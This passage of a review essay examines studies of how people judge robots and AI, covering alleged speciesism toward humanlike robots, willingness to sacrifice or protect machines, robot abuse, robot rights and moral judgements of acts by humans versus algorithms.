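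The researchers then tested a chain of causes with a method called serial mediation. They proposed that the word "robot" makes people think of the woman as non-living, which makes them think she lacks inner qualities and therefore expect worse service. The method estimates the strength of each link and multiplies these estimates to get the strength of the whole chain. It also estimates how much the label would still affect expected service among participants who gave the same answers about biology and inner qualities.

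The robot label lowered the service rating by 1.56 points before this adjustment. The remaining difference was 0.19 points, which was not statistically significant, and inconsistent signs in the paper make it unclear whether it favoured the human or the robot. The full chain accounted for 1.07 points, but this estimate was very imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 2.33).

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people deny robots inner qualities and rate them lower because robots are not biological. The result fits the quality explanation equally well. In the formula P = s + wD, D is the human's lead in the relevant quality, which participants here put at 5.29 points. If people prefer the human only because they think she has a richer inner life, the preference should disappear among those who rate the two inner lives equally, and it more or less did.

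The near-zero remainder isn't strong evidence that s, the bonus for simply being human, is zero. The reported p-value of 0.706 implies a margin of error of about one point in either direction, so s could still make up more than half the original gap. The researchers also adjusted for answers about whether the robot is a biological being, which is almost the same question as whether it is a robot. This adjustment removes much of the label's effect, whatever its cause, and would also remove a plain preference for living things from the remainder.

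More of the gap remained in Study 2, where the researchers adjusted only for beliefs about consciousness and a soul. Those beliefs accounted for about 2.2 of the 3.8 points between the human and the perfect robot. (The paper gives 2.4, but the figures for the two robots appear to be swapped, judging by the group averages.) The other 1.6 points could reflect a preference for humans as such, or qualities that Study 2 didn't measure, such as empathy.

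Mediation also doesn't prove that the beliefs caused the ratings. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so we know that the label lowered the service ratings, but they didn't assign the beliefs. Participants rated the service before they answered the questions about biology and inner qualities, so someone who disliked the idea of a robot shop assistant could have called it soulless afterwards to match. A general enthusiasm for technology could raise both the service ratings and the ratings of biology and inner qualities. The order of the beliefs is uncertain too, since people might first decide that the robot has no inner life and then hesitate to call it a living thing.

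The answers seem to have been noisy, since the human averaged only 7.62 for being a living organism and a biological being, when she should have scored close to 10. Some participants may have doubted that she was real, or paid little attention. Such errors make the statistical adjustment less reliable.

### Changing what people believe about robot minds

Changing people's beliefs about minds is a better way to test whether those beliefs matter. In Study 4, 200 people watched one of two videos. In one, a professor argued that robots could have a conscious mind like ours, because physical brain processes fully explain the mind and a machine could reproduce them. In the other, the professor argued that robots could not, because the mind has a non-material side that a machine can't copy. Participants then wrote about why the argument they had heard was probably true, which tends to make people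 adopt a view.

The videos had the intended effect on people's belief that robots could eventually have conscious minds, which averaged 6.36 after the first video and 3.02 after the second. Participants then saw a picture of Erica, a real humanoid robot.

| Rating from 0 to 10 | Robots cannot be conscious | Robots can be conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort in a shop with robot staff | 3.88 | 5.11 |
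| Comfort in a restaurant with robot staff | 3.71 | 5.19 |
| Interest in a robot companion | 1.87 | 3.50 |
| Threat to human safety | 4.33 | 4.21 |
| Threat to human jobs | 6.35 | 6.09 |
| Blurring of the line between humans and machines | 4.08 | 5.06 |

People who watched a video saying that robots could be conscious were more comfortable with them than people who watched the other video. They were also more likely to direct a one-dollar donation to a group described as promoting humanlike robots (50% against 40%), but this difference was not significant. Because participants were randomly assigned to the videos, this experiment is the paper's best evidence that a judged quality affects people's preferences. The result is also slightly awkward for the researchers' own account, because people determined to keep robots below humans would have little reason to change their views after a single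 video, especially one that participants found less convincing than the other (5.82 against 6.82).

The effect is also about the right size to explain the gap in service ratings. Each extra point of belief in robot minds was associated with about 0.37 more points of comfort in the shop. At that rate, the 5.29-point lead in inner qualities in Study 3 would correspond to almost two points, which is more than the gap. The studies measured different beliefs and used different pictures, so this shows only that differences in judged qualities could plausibly explain the gap.

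Study 4 has weaknesses. People who have just written a defence of robot consciousness may guess what the researchers hope to find. A video about how much machines could do might also make people warmer to robots in general. The robot was Erica, which represented imperfect machines in Study 2, so the results are not strictly about perfect ones. The study didn't compare Erica with a human, so we can't tell whether a belief in robot minds would have closed the gap completely. Nor can we tell which video changed people's views, because every group watched one.

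The last row of the table concerns what psychologists call a threat to human distinctiveness, the worry that humanlike machines blur the line between us and them. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research linking this worry to resistance to service robots and less support for robotics research. In Study 4, believing that robots have minds increased both this worry and people's comfort with robots. If people denied that robots have minds mainly to protect their own sense of being special, we would expect those who came to believe in robot minds to feel worse about robots. The worry may still have reduced their comfort slightly.

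*Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences*, a survey of attitudes to AI, also found a fairly small role for threats to human identity, which were not among the strongest of the many predictors it tested. The strongest included "substratism" (roughly, the attitude that a being counts for less because of the material it is made of), being a science-fiction fan, and "techno-animism" (roughly, the idea that machines can have something like a spirit).

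### Do speciesist people react more strongly?

In Study 5, the researchers adapted Caviola and colleagues' Speciesism Scale, partly by replacing "animals" with "robots". They gave it to 900 people and invited them back two days later to rate a shop employee. One group rated an employee presented as a human, and another rated one presented as a perfect robot. A third group rated a supposed human, learned that it had been a robot, and rated it again. The final sample was 610 because many people didn't return and others skipped questions.

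The robot scored 0.77 points lower than the human overall, but the gap depended on people's scale scores. A floodlight analysis finds the scores at which a difference between groups becomes statistically significant. Here, the gap was significant only among the 65% of participants who scored above 4.4 on the 11-point scale, and was estimated at 1.27 points. A larger sample would probably have put the threshold lower, so this doesn't mean that people start to discriminate at 4.4.

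People may agree with the scale's statements because of what they believe about minds, as with the animal version, so the gap may not come from speciesism. The statements include that robots will always count for less than humans morally, that humans should always have the right to use robots as they want, and that trading robots like possessions should always be acceptable. Someone who is sure robots feel nothing could agree with all three, and the quality explanation also predicts that this person would rate the robot lower. A fourth statement, about whether robots that become indistinguishable from humans should have basic legal rights, comes closer to what the researchers need, but it doesn't specify what is going on inside those robots.

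Piazza argues in *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism* that the animal version may mostly measure support for exploiting animals, because five of its six statements are about whether people approve of using animals and only one is about whether animals count for less. This problem is worse with robots, since almost everyone sees buying and selling them as ordinary commerce.

The third group doesn't fully fit the researchers' account either. After learning the truth, its members rated the robot 5.53, about the same as people who had known from the start, even though they had presumably thought of the employee as a person with feelings a few minutes earlier. Yet their speciesism scores did not predict their ratings. The researchers suggest that even people with low scores resented the deception. That may be right, but the scale still predicted ratings in only one of the two groups who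 rated a robot.

Participants found the perfect robot about as easy to imagine as the human (7.71 against 7.86), and the researchers take this as reassurance that the scenarios worked. But participants weren't asked whether they could imagine that it feels like something to be that robot, which is much harder than picturing a robot that looks like a shop assistant.

### Robots sent to die in mines

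Only Study 6 of the six studies measured moral concern. It draws on research about eating meat. Many people like both animals and meat, and psychologists have proposed that they reduce the resulting cognitive dissonance (discomfort at a conflict between one's beliefs and behaviour) by thinking of farm animals as having less of a mind.

Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, tested the idea on Australian students. In their first study, students attributed less of a mind to the animals they were more willing to eat (a correlation of −0.42 across 32 animals). This could be because people avoid eating animals they think are clever, so in the second study 66 meat eaters rated a cow and a sheep, one described as moving to other paddocks to graze and the other as going to an abattoir to become supermarket meat. Participants rated the minds of the animals bound for slaughter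 slightly lower, at 4.08 against 4.30 out of 7. In a third study, people who expected to eat meat shortly afterwards denied more of the animals' mental capacities, and those who denied more tended to feel less bad.

*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first two studies with 959 American participants and confirmed both results. The abattoir story had an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 in the original. In both versions the animal bound for slaughter always came second, so order could explain part of the effect. The paper did not repeat the third study, which tested dissonance most directly.

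De Freitas and colleagues applied the same idea to robots. They told participants that humans had created a robot "indistinguishable from humans, both physically and mentally", and showed them a video in which an AI-generated avatar introduced itself as the robot. One group read nothing more. A second read that the robots' parts slowly wear out until the robots die. A third read that people send the robots to places too dangerous for humans, such as radioactive mines, where radiation damages them and they die early. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the story, 519 participants remained.

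| Rating from 0 to 100 | No further story | Natural wear | Radioactive mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot would understand harm to itself | 47.2 | 48.6 | 40.1 |
| Moral concern for the robot | 51.1 | 49.5 | 35.3 |

The mines made a significant difference, but the middle group shows that merely mentioning the robots' deaths did not. The effect on judgements of whether the robot would understand harm was 0.25 to 0.30 standard deviations, about as large as the effect in the meat studies.

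Moral concern fell about twice as far, and the denial of mind explains only about a quarter of the fall. In the study's mediation analysis, lower ratings of understanding accounted for 4.2 of the 15.8 points between the mine group and the group with no further story. The rest may have come from participants seeing a justification for sacrificing the robot. They judged whether it would be wrong to let the robot die when its death could be avoided, or to exploit it for personal gain, and in the mine story the robots were taking the place of humans who would otherwise have died. That could make sacrificing the robot seem less wrong without lowering people's view of its mind.

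The participants also had much less at stake than someone about to eat meat. They didn't own a mine or give any orders, and the study didn't measure whether they felt any discomfort. Some may instead have inferred that the robots might not understand much after all, since engineers who know them are willing to send them to die.

Study 6's biggest gap is that it had no human group. De Freitas and colleagues say that people deny minds in this way only to beings outside their own species, which would make the mine result a sign of speciesism. But Bastian and colleagues cite research in which people deny minds to other people to justify treating them badly or failing to help them. If participants had read about human labourers in a radioactive mine, their concern might have fallen too. Without that comparison, the study shows that people may adjust their view of a victim's mind when someone mistreats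 the victim, but not that they do this more to robots than to humans.

Harm can also have the opposite effect. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) told 429 people in one experiment and 677 in another about a robot called George. Half read that George's caretaker regularly oiled his circuits, and half that the caretaker stabbed a scalpel into his sensors. Those who read about the stabbing thought George slightly more capable of feeling pain. In the second experiment, for example, when George was described as able to detect and show emotions, they rated his capacity for pain at 2.73 out of 7, compared with 2.14 among those who read about the oiling.

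Reading about the abuse didn't significantly change how people rated the rest of George's mind overall, because two effects cancelled out. The abuse led people to see more pain in him, and people who saw more pain also saw more of a mind. But among people who gave him the same pain rating, those who had read about the abuse saw slightly less of a mind. Wieringa and colleagues suggest that people may sympathise at first and then talk themselves out of it, though they say their data can't establish this.

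The two papers need not conflict. A cruel caretaker made George suffer, and nobody benefited. The mine robots died doing something useful, so people had more reason to want the practice to be acceptable. Wieringa and colleagues also asked about pain, while De Freitas and colleagues asked whether the robot would understand what was happening to it.

Telling participants that George could detect and show emotions raised their ratings of his pain considerably more than the abuse did, although the average rating stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every group. Judgements of robot pain therefore seem to depend more on the robot's apparent abilities than on whether someone has mistreated it.

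### Is it speciesist to doubt that a robot has a mind?

De Freitas and colleagues regard the low ratings for consciousness and inner qualities as part of the bias. They say that their studies give robots and humans the same capabilities, and that people still deny that the robots have them. They consider this an especially strong demonstration of speciesism, because impaired humans and clever monkeys, the usual comparison, also differ in other real ways.

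But the studies never told participants that the robot had the same inner experience as a human. In Study 3, participants read that the robot was indistinguishable "in every way", and then that it would look and move like a human, pass as one in long conversations and do everything that human employees do at work. The word "mentally" in Study 6 came closest, but the explanation that followed was only that people who had met the robot couldn't tell it wasn't human. "Indistinguishable" naturally means that we can't tell two things apart, and we may be unable to tell a robot that feels from one that only acts as if it does. An abstract for a talk by one of the researchers, Schmitt, in *Robot Or Human?*, describes the robots as indistinguishable in "appearance and behavior", which fits the materials better than the paper's own phrase, "appearance and mind".

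Even if the researchers meant to stipulate that the robot and the human had equal minds, the participants didn't accept this. The chimpanzee study excluded people who put the chimpanzees' minds five or more points below the humans' on a 100-point scale. Participants in Study 3 put the robot more than five points below the human on a *10-point* scale, so a similar rule would probably have excluded most of them. The study therefore shows how people treat a robot they think has little or no inner life, and in that case the species and quality explanations make the same prediction.

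Participants may have been unreasonable to think this. The researchers point out that people accept a living organism's claim to be conscious and reject the same claim from a silicon robot. But there is a fairly good reason to treat the two claims differently. I know that I am conscious, and other people have brains like mine and a similar evolutionary history, so their behaviour is not my only evidence that they are conscious too. A robot built to pass as human would claim to be conscious whether or not it was. Flattery notes in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* that some philosophers think robots could never be sentient, while others expect that they will be. Participants who sided with the sceptics were taking a position in an open dispute. Using a being's material as evidence about whether it feels is also different from thinking the being matters less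 morally because of that material.

Whether favouring humans over robots is speciesist depends on the definition of speciesism. Piazza wants psychologists to return to the philosopher Peter Singer's definition, on which speciesism means treating beings differently because of their species when their interests are morally equivalent, for example when a horse and a person would feel the same amount of pain. By that standard, someone who thinks that a robot feels nothing isn't being speciesist towards it, because they don't think it has an equivalent interest. Some philosophers also doubt that speciesism correctly describes how people treat animals. *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (Jaquet, 2025) defends the usual view that it does.

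A doubt about robot minds can still be a prejudice if people hold it because it suits them. It looks more like an ordinary opinion than an excuse if it responds to arguments rather than to convenience, and there is some evidence that it responds to both. Ratings of whether robots could be conscious differed by 3.3 points out of 10 between the opposing videos in Study 4. The mine story in Study 6, which gave people a possible motive to think less of the robots, lowered ratings of the robots' understanding by 7 or 8 points out of 100. The comparison is loose because the questions were different, but convenience seems to have affected people's beliefs about robot minds much less than a professor's argument did.

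## Which robots and AIs people are willing to protect

People are much more willing to protect some machines than others, depending on how a robot looks, what it seems to feel and how it treats people. Species membership alone can't explain these differences, because no machine is human. It could still explain any gap that remains between humans and the most favoured machine.

### Sacrificing a robot to save people

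In *Saving the Robot or the Human?* (2019), Sari Nijssen, Markus Paulus and colleagues used a version of the trolley problem in which participants decided whether to sacrifice one individual to save several injured people. The individual was a human, a humanlike robot or a robot that was obviously a machine. Participants also read either a neutral story about the robot or one that described it as having human attributes, such as compassion or its own experiences and thoughts.

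*Caring About Robots* (2019) summarises two experiments in which participants sacrificed robots more readily than humans. They were less willing to sacrifice a robot if it looked human or if the story had given it human attributes. The second experiment compared stories in which the robot acted on its own initiative with stories in which it had feelings, and the feelings made more difference. In Gray and colleagues' survey of 13 characters, reluctance to harm a character was also more closely related to perceived experience than to perceived agency.

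Some accounts made the finding sound more dramatic. ISPR's *Robot on the trolley car track* (2019), a reposted news story, has the heading "Is Robot Life Worth More Than Human Life?" LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), a press release from Paulus's university in Munich, says that "many" of those who read about the robot's emotions were ready to sacrifice the injured humans to spare it, but gives no figure. *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), from Nijssen's university, is more careful. It reports that participants found the dilemma harder, and were less likely to sacrifice the robot, when the researchers presented it as conscious. That could be true even if most participants still sacrificed the robot.

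Even if people flatly refused to sacrifice the robot, that wouldn't show that they value it above the injured people. In the trolley problem, most people would divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but most refuse to push one man to his death to save five. They refuse because they object to doing the harm themselves, not because they think one life is worth more than five. The fair comparison is between sacrificing a robot and sacrificing a human to save the same group, and in that comparison people protected the human more.

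*Adults, not children, prefer friendly looking robots* (2021) reports Nijssen's later finding that a human appearance matters more to adults, while children care whether the robot expresses human emotions and has human thoughts. Stories may also affect what people do to an actual robot. Wieringa and colleagues cite an experiment in which people hesitated more before hitting a bug-shaped robot with a hammer if they had read about its preferences and experiences.

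### Eleven features compared

A robot that looks human, shows emotions and cares about others differs from a plain machine in several ways, so it's hard to tell which of them people respond to. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) used a conjoint experiment to separate the effects of these differences. The method comes from market research, where a company might randomly vary a phone's price, size and colour to find out how much each one affects buyers.

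The 1,163 American participants each saw 13 pairs of "artificial beings" and chose which being in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm, which produced judgements of 30,238 descriptions. The beings could vary on eleven features, but each participant was shown only seven of these, and saw the same seven in every pair. For most features, a computer randomly set the level at "not at all", "somewhat" or "to a great extent".

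Each feature was assigned separately at random, so beings that expressed emotions to a great extent were, on average, no more cooperative or humanlike than beings that expressed none. Participants chose the highly expressive beings 22.1 percentage points more often, and the emotions must be the reason. Participants always chose one being from each pair, so the average rate was 50%. This implies that they chose beings with no emotional expression about 39% of the time, somewhat expressive beings about 49% and very expressive ones about 61%.

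The table gives the increase over "not at all", in percentage points, for the eight features that used all three levels.

| Feature | Somewhat | To a great extent |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 11.3 | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 10.1 | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 7.0 | 11.3 |
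| Acts autonomously | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 5.5 | 9.1 |

Participants chose beings with a robot-like body 6.6 points more often than beings with no physical body, and beings with a humanlike body 15.9 points more often. Great intelligence added 8.4 points over moderate intelligence. Participants also chose social companions 8 to 12 points more often than beings that worked for a business, provided entertainment or served as subjects of experiments.

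One task shows how the effects combine. Both beings were very autonomous and somewhat intelligent, so those features cancel out. The second being had some moral judgement while the first had none (11.3 points), was a companion rather than an experimental subject (8.2), and had a humanlike body rather than a robot-like one (9.3). The first being was more cooperative (7.7) and ran a more complex program (5.5). The second being's advantages total 28.8 points and the first's total 13.2, a difference of 15.6. If the effects add up, about 66% of people would think it more wrong to harm the second being.

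### Why a machine's good conduct counts

The two strongest features were acting on moral judgements and expressing emotions, with no significant difference between them. Recognising emotions, cooperating and having a humanlike body formed the next group. So a machine's good conduct affects how wrong people think it is to *harm* the machine, as well as how much they approve of what it does. (Whether good conduct ought to earn a being this protection is a question for philosophers.)

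Ladak and colleagues found that people are more willing to protect machines with a strong moral sense. Moral typecasting would lead us to expect the opposite. Gray and Wegner found that people see those who do good as less vulnerable, so a machine with a strong moral sense should seem less in need of protection. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a threat to their jobs, identity or even survival, and grant it moral consideration only if it means well.

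Another possibility is that people treat good conduct as a sign of a mind and aren't rewarding the conduct itself. Ladak and colleagues described only behaviour, such as "expresses emotions", because some people think a machine can't feel anything. Participants could still infer feelings from the behaviour, and a machine that acts on right and wrong may seem more likely to have an inner life. The researchers cite Swiderska and Kuester's *Robots as Malevolent Agents*, which found that people attribute more capacity for experience to robots with good intentions than to robots with bad or neutral ones.

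The results for damage avoidance make it harder to explain everything by feeling alone. Of the 11 features, trying to avoid damage is perhaps the closest to what an animal in pain does, yet it had only about half the effect of moral judgement. This is some evidence for the threat explanation, because a machine that strongly protects itself might also resist being switched off. But participants may equally have thought of a robot vacuum cleaner, which avoids damage by steering round the stairs but doesn't feel anything.

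Of the experiment's findings, the effect of a humanlike body comes closest to a preference for humans as such. Ladak and colleagues doubt that people were only inferring a mind from the body, because a body's shape is poor evidence of what goes on inside and the descriptions already covered emotions, language and other signs of a mind. They suggest that people may favour whatever resembles them, as they favour their own group. *Our Robots, Our Team* similarly proposes that a humanlike robot should fit into a human group more readily. But each participant in the experiment saw only seven features, so they still had to use the body to judge whatever the description left out. When the researchers asked 20 other people to explain their choices, almost half said they had chosen beings whose features made them seem more human, which could mean the body, the mind or both.

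The design's main limit is that no pair included a human. In the formula P = s + wD, s is the bonus for being human. When both beings are machines, neither gets the bonus, so the experiment can estimate the weight people give to various qualities but can't estimate s. People might value a machine with every favoured feature as much as a human, or far less. Participants also had to choose one being each time, so even someone who thinks it is never wrong to harm a machine would have produced a ranking. A gain of 23.7 points means that people chose the machine more often, not that they thought harming it was seriously wrong.

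The sample also wasn't representative of the United States, the choices were hypothetical, and "somewhat" may not describe equal amounts of complexity and cooperation. The purpose effect is ambiguous because harming a companion robot may hurt the person attached to it. Ladak and colleagues mention a study in which users of Replika, a companionship chatbot, felt guilty about causing its "death" by deleting the app.

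A study of preschoolers, *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, did include humans. The children judged dilemmas about sacrificing some individuals to save others, after learning whether the humans or robots involved had behaved well or badly. They rated saving well-behaved humans and well-behaved robots as about equally appropriate, but rated saving a badly behaved human as more appropriate than saving a badly behaved robot. People may therefore see humans as deserving protection however they behave, but robots only when they behave well. The children's choices about whether to intervene also seemed to favour humans, but that difference disappeared in a second statistical analysis. Preschoolers also may not be a good guide to adults, who put humans further ahead of animals than children do.

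### Kicking a robot and kicking a man

*The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020) compared how people judge the abuse of a human and of a robot. The study used a hoax video in which engineers appear to kick, taunt and eventually shoot a robot. The company that made the video had filmed an actor and then replaced him with a computer-generated robot, so the same abuse existed in two versions. Each participant watched 14 clips of one version and rated the behaviour from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (required).

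Participants rated the mistreatment 2.40 on average when the victim was a man and 2.53 when it was a robot, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference was not significant, and the researchers conclude that participants thought mistreating the robot was as immoral as mistreating the man.

That conclusion is too strong. The analysis included only 127 people, so the data are compatible with a gap of about a third of a point, or half a standard deviation. The researchers also excluded 39 people, mostly for finding the clips unrealistic. With everyone included, abuse of the robot was slightly more acceptable (2.61 against 2.41), and the p-value fell from 0.275 to 0.076, still above the usual 0.05 threshold. Ratings of the robot clips also varied more, so some participants may have minded the abuse much less than others.

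Nobody saw both versions, either. People who see only one may judge the kicking of a robot by the standards for treating machines, and the kicking of a man by the standards for treating people. If asked which was worse, most would probably say kicking the man.

Even equal ratings wouldn't show equal moral status, because participants were rating the bullies' behaviour. They could object to it as a sign of bad character without thinking that anyone had wronged the robot. Bartneck and Keijsers consider this explanation but prefer the view that participants saw the robot as humanlike. They cite the ratings of two other clips, in which the victim fights back. Participants found this more acceptable from the man (3.74) than from the robot (2.99), so they didn't object equally to all aggression. But this result concerns aggression by the robot, so it doesn't explain why participants objected to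 aggression against it.

The story of George, a robot whose caretaker stabs a scalpel into his sensors, gives more support to the character explanation. Wieringa and colleagues' participants rated the stabbing 2.33 in one experiment and 2.72 in the other, on a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), while they rated oiling his circuits just over 5 in both. Telling them that George could detect and show emotions made them think him considerably more capable of pain, but it didn't make them rate the stabbing as significantly more wrong, though the averages leaned that way in both experiments. If they had objected mainly because George might be hurt, the stabbing should have seemed clearly worse when he seemed more able to feel it. They also thought a caretaker who stabbed George was generally a much less kind and helpful person. This doesn't prove that they disliked the stabbing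 because of the caretaker's character, but it fits that explanation well.

In *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who thinks that cruelty to a robot is a real vice but doubts that kindness to one is a real virtue. They had 146 people read about someone treating a robot well or badly, then rate that person's virtues and how permissible the action was. Participants seemed to credit good treatment about as much as they condemned bad treatment, which didn't confirm Sparrow's asymmetry. The result is weak evidence against it, because answers to the three questions about permissibility were barely consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.29, where 1 is perfect).

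### Robots that look more human

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 people one of three videos. In one, a person pulled the legs off a spider-like robot. In the others, people laughed at a two-legged robot or a humanoid one while kicking and pushing it over. People who saw the two-legged or humanoid robot were angrier than those who saw the spider-like one, by a little over one point in each case. They were also more willing to have the robot as a friend.

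People may have reacted less strongly to the spider's abuse because they care more about humanlike robots, and participants did rate the spider as the least human. But the videos also showed different kinds of abuse. Pulling off legs does more damage than pushing, so the weaker reaction to it is surprising, but it can look like an engineering test, as one viewer assumed. People who laugh as they kick something look like bullies, and some of the extra anger may have been at the laughing.

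The viewers' comments suggest that many were thinking about the bullies. "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" asked one. Another, who had watched the spider, wrote: "It is morally acceptable, I still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain." A single scale of moral concern can't easily capture this second reaction, because the viewer felt for the robot but considered its treatment morally acceptable.

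Yang and colleagues also used moral foundations theory to compare participants who gave relatively more weight to care and fairness with those who gave relatively more to loyalty, authority and purity. The first group were more willing to be physically close to the robot they had seen. In written answers, they more often considered what robots might become, and some would legally protect robots that became sentient. However, the effect of a robot's type on people's reactions didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the evidence that they reason differently about humanlike robots comes mainly from the researchers' interpretation of the written answers.

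### Harm and the robot's apparent mind

Abuse can also lead people to credit the victim with more of a mind. Swiderska and Kuester trace this idea to Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013), who called it the "harm-made mind". They found that people attributed more of a mind to a comatose patient, and even a corpse, when someone had deliberately harmed them. The proposed explanation is that people understand a wrong as something one individual does to another, so when they see a clear wrongdoer, they automatically infer a victim who can suffer.

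With George, an opposite effect cancelled this one out. Apart from making people see more pain in him, the abuse made them see slightly less of a mind, and this reduction was clear for his capacity to feel but not for his capacity to think and act. People may have been talking themselves out of their sympathy, but Wieringa and colleagues also suggest that a machine with feelings is eerie, and that denying it a mind makes it less so.

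If mistreatment changes how much feeling people think a machine has, a correlation between perceived feeling and moral concern doesn't show which came first. This is less of a problem for Nijssen's experiments and the conjoint study, because the researchers set the machine's features before asking about harm.

### Which rights people would grant

Objecting to cruelty toward robots is a smaller step than granting them rights. In *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks (2022) asked 439 people about 20 possible rights for robots, adapted from human rights treaties, animal rights, company law and proposals specific to robots. People were more willing to grant robots the right to updates and access to energy than the right to vote or own property.

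The more popular rights, such as being charged and updated, are rather like car maintenance. They benefit the robot's owner, so people can support them without any concern for the robot. Rights to vote and own property, by contrast, would give robots power over people, or at least a share of what people have. Bartneck and Keijsers describe a similar pattern among 15-year-olds who had watched a researcher lock a protesting robot in a closet. Slightly more than half thought it wrong to hurt the robot in this way, but fewer than one in ten thought it wrong to own or sell it.

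In De Graaf and colleagues' survey, people were more willing to grant robots rights if they believed robots could think and feel, or would be able to in future. The quality explanation predicts this, but people who already like robots might be more inclined both to credit them with minds and to grant them rights. Ladak and colleagues describe a similar pattern in other surveys, where most people don't yet consider AI systems to matter morally, but many give some support to protecting them from cruelty and to legal rights for any that turn out to be sentient.

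## The same act by a person and by a machine

People judge acts by machines as well as acts towards them. If they rate the same act differently depending on whether a person or a machine does it, the difference may come from a preference for humans or from a belief that machines, unlike people, lack intentions.

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo and colleagues, 2021) reports dozens of experiments that looked for this effect. The researchers randomly assigned 5,904 people in the United States to read about either human or machine actions, so no participant compared the two directly.

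### A failed evacuation

In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm is responsible for the town's safety and can either try to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success, or save half the people for certain. The story has three endings for each decision-maker, and about 150 to 200 people rated each of the six versions.

| Decision and result | How moral the act was | How much people liked the decision-maker | How intentional the act was |
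|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to save everyone and fails | Politician rated better | Politician liked more | About equal |
| Tries to save everyone and succeeds | Politician rated better | Politician liked more | Politician's more intentional |
| Saves half | Almost no difference | No difference | Politician's more intentional |

The failed evacuation produced the most striking result. Hidalgo reports in *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference* that people rated the politician's attempt positively and the algorithm's negatively. They also thought the algorithm's action was more harmful and were less likely to say they would have done the same. The researchers found similar results when they replaced the tsunami with a forest fire or a hurricane.

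Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see a politician who fails as someone who tried to do the right thing, and an algorithm that fails as a defective product. This explanation relies on judged qualities, because it depends on people crediting the politician with good motives. Participants thought that both had acted about equally intentionally, so the politician's advantage would have to come from what they thought he was trying to do.

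People also rated the politician better when the evacuation succeeded, which fits the general reluctance Bigman and Gray describe in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. But a general reluctance should also have lowered the algorithm's rating when it chose to save half, and it didn't. Participants may have objected specifically to an algorithm gambling with people's lives. Voters elect politicians to make such choices, so the politician differed from the algorithm in authority as well as in being human.

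### Outcomes and intentions

The researchers sum up their findings in the sentence "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes". They base this on a statistical model of more than 27,000 responses, which predicts how wrong people find an act from how harmful and how intentional they think it is:

W = a + bH + cI + dHI

W is wrongness, from 0 (extremely right) to 1 (extremely wrong). H is harm and I is intention, each also from 0 to 1. The last term, dHI, lets harm count for more when people think it was intended. The researchers estimated a, b, c and d separately for humans and machines.

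For a pure accident, I is zero and the effect of harm is b, which was about 0.35 for machines and 0.18 for humans. A serious accident therefore counted roughly twice as much against a machine. For a fully intentional act, the effect of harm is b + d, which was about 0.65 for machines and 0.70 for humans. People thus judged humans much more leniently than machines for accidental harm, but not for deliberate harm.

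The slogan exaggerates this difference. Perceived harm on its own explained over 40% of the variation in how wrong people judged an act to be, for both humans and machines, while perceived intention on its own explained no more than 2%, even for humans. People judge both largely by the harm done, but they also give considerable weight to whether a human intended the harm, and less to whether a machine did.

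People also tended to attribute either a lot of intention or very little to humans, and a moderate amount to machines. A driver who swerves to avoid a falling tree and hits a pedestrian has had bad luck, while a recruiter who keeps rejecting minority applicants presumably means to. An algorithm that does either seems partly at fault.

The researchers acknowledge one serious weakness in their model. They varied whether a person or a machine acted, but participants supplied the harm and intention scores, and the label "machine" changed those scores. When a falling tree caused the accident, for example, participants rated it as more harmful if the car was driving itself. Someone who disliked self-driving cars might rate the harm higher for that reason, and the model would then count the dislike as concern about harm.

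### A machine described as having more of a mind

If people judge machines differently because they think machines have less of a mind, they should judge a machine more like a person when it is described as having more of one. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested this with 625 people in the UK. Their study is the most direct test of whether judged qualities explain the difference in how people judge conduct.

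Participants all read about a character called Alice, who was human in one group and a machine in the other four. The machine was described as having or lacking agency (planning and acting) and as having or lacking experience (feeling). Participants rated Alice's mind and then judged her conduct in nine scenarios, including the failed tsunami evacuation, plagiarised song lyrics and a road accident. The researchers fitted the same kind of model as before.

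The descriptions of agency made a difference. The table gives the wrongness, from 0 to 1, that Zhang and colleagues' published equations predict for five kinds of act.

| Kind of act | Human | Machine with low agency | Machine with high agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme harm by accident | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Extreme harm on purpose | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| No harm, done on purpose | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
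| No harm, not intended | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Median harm (0.4) and intention (0.2) | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

People judged a low-agency machine much more harshly than a human for a terrible accident, and less harshly for doing something terrible on purpose. When they read that the machine could plan and act, they excused it more for the accident and blamed it more for the deliberate act, so both differences nearly disappeared.

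The researchers averaged the gap between the human and machine equations over every combination of harm and intention. The average gap was 0.0675 for low-agency machines and 0.0298 for high-agency ones, so describing the machine as having agency reduced it by about 56%. On the five-point scale that participants used, the gap fell from about a quarter of a point to about an eighth.

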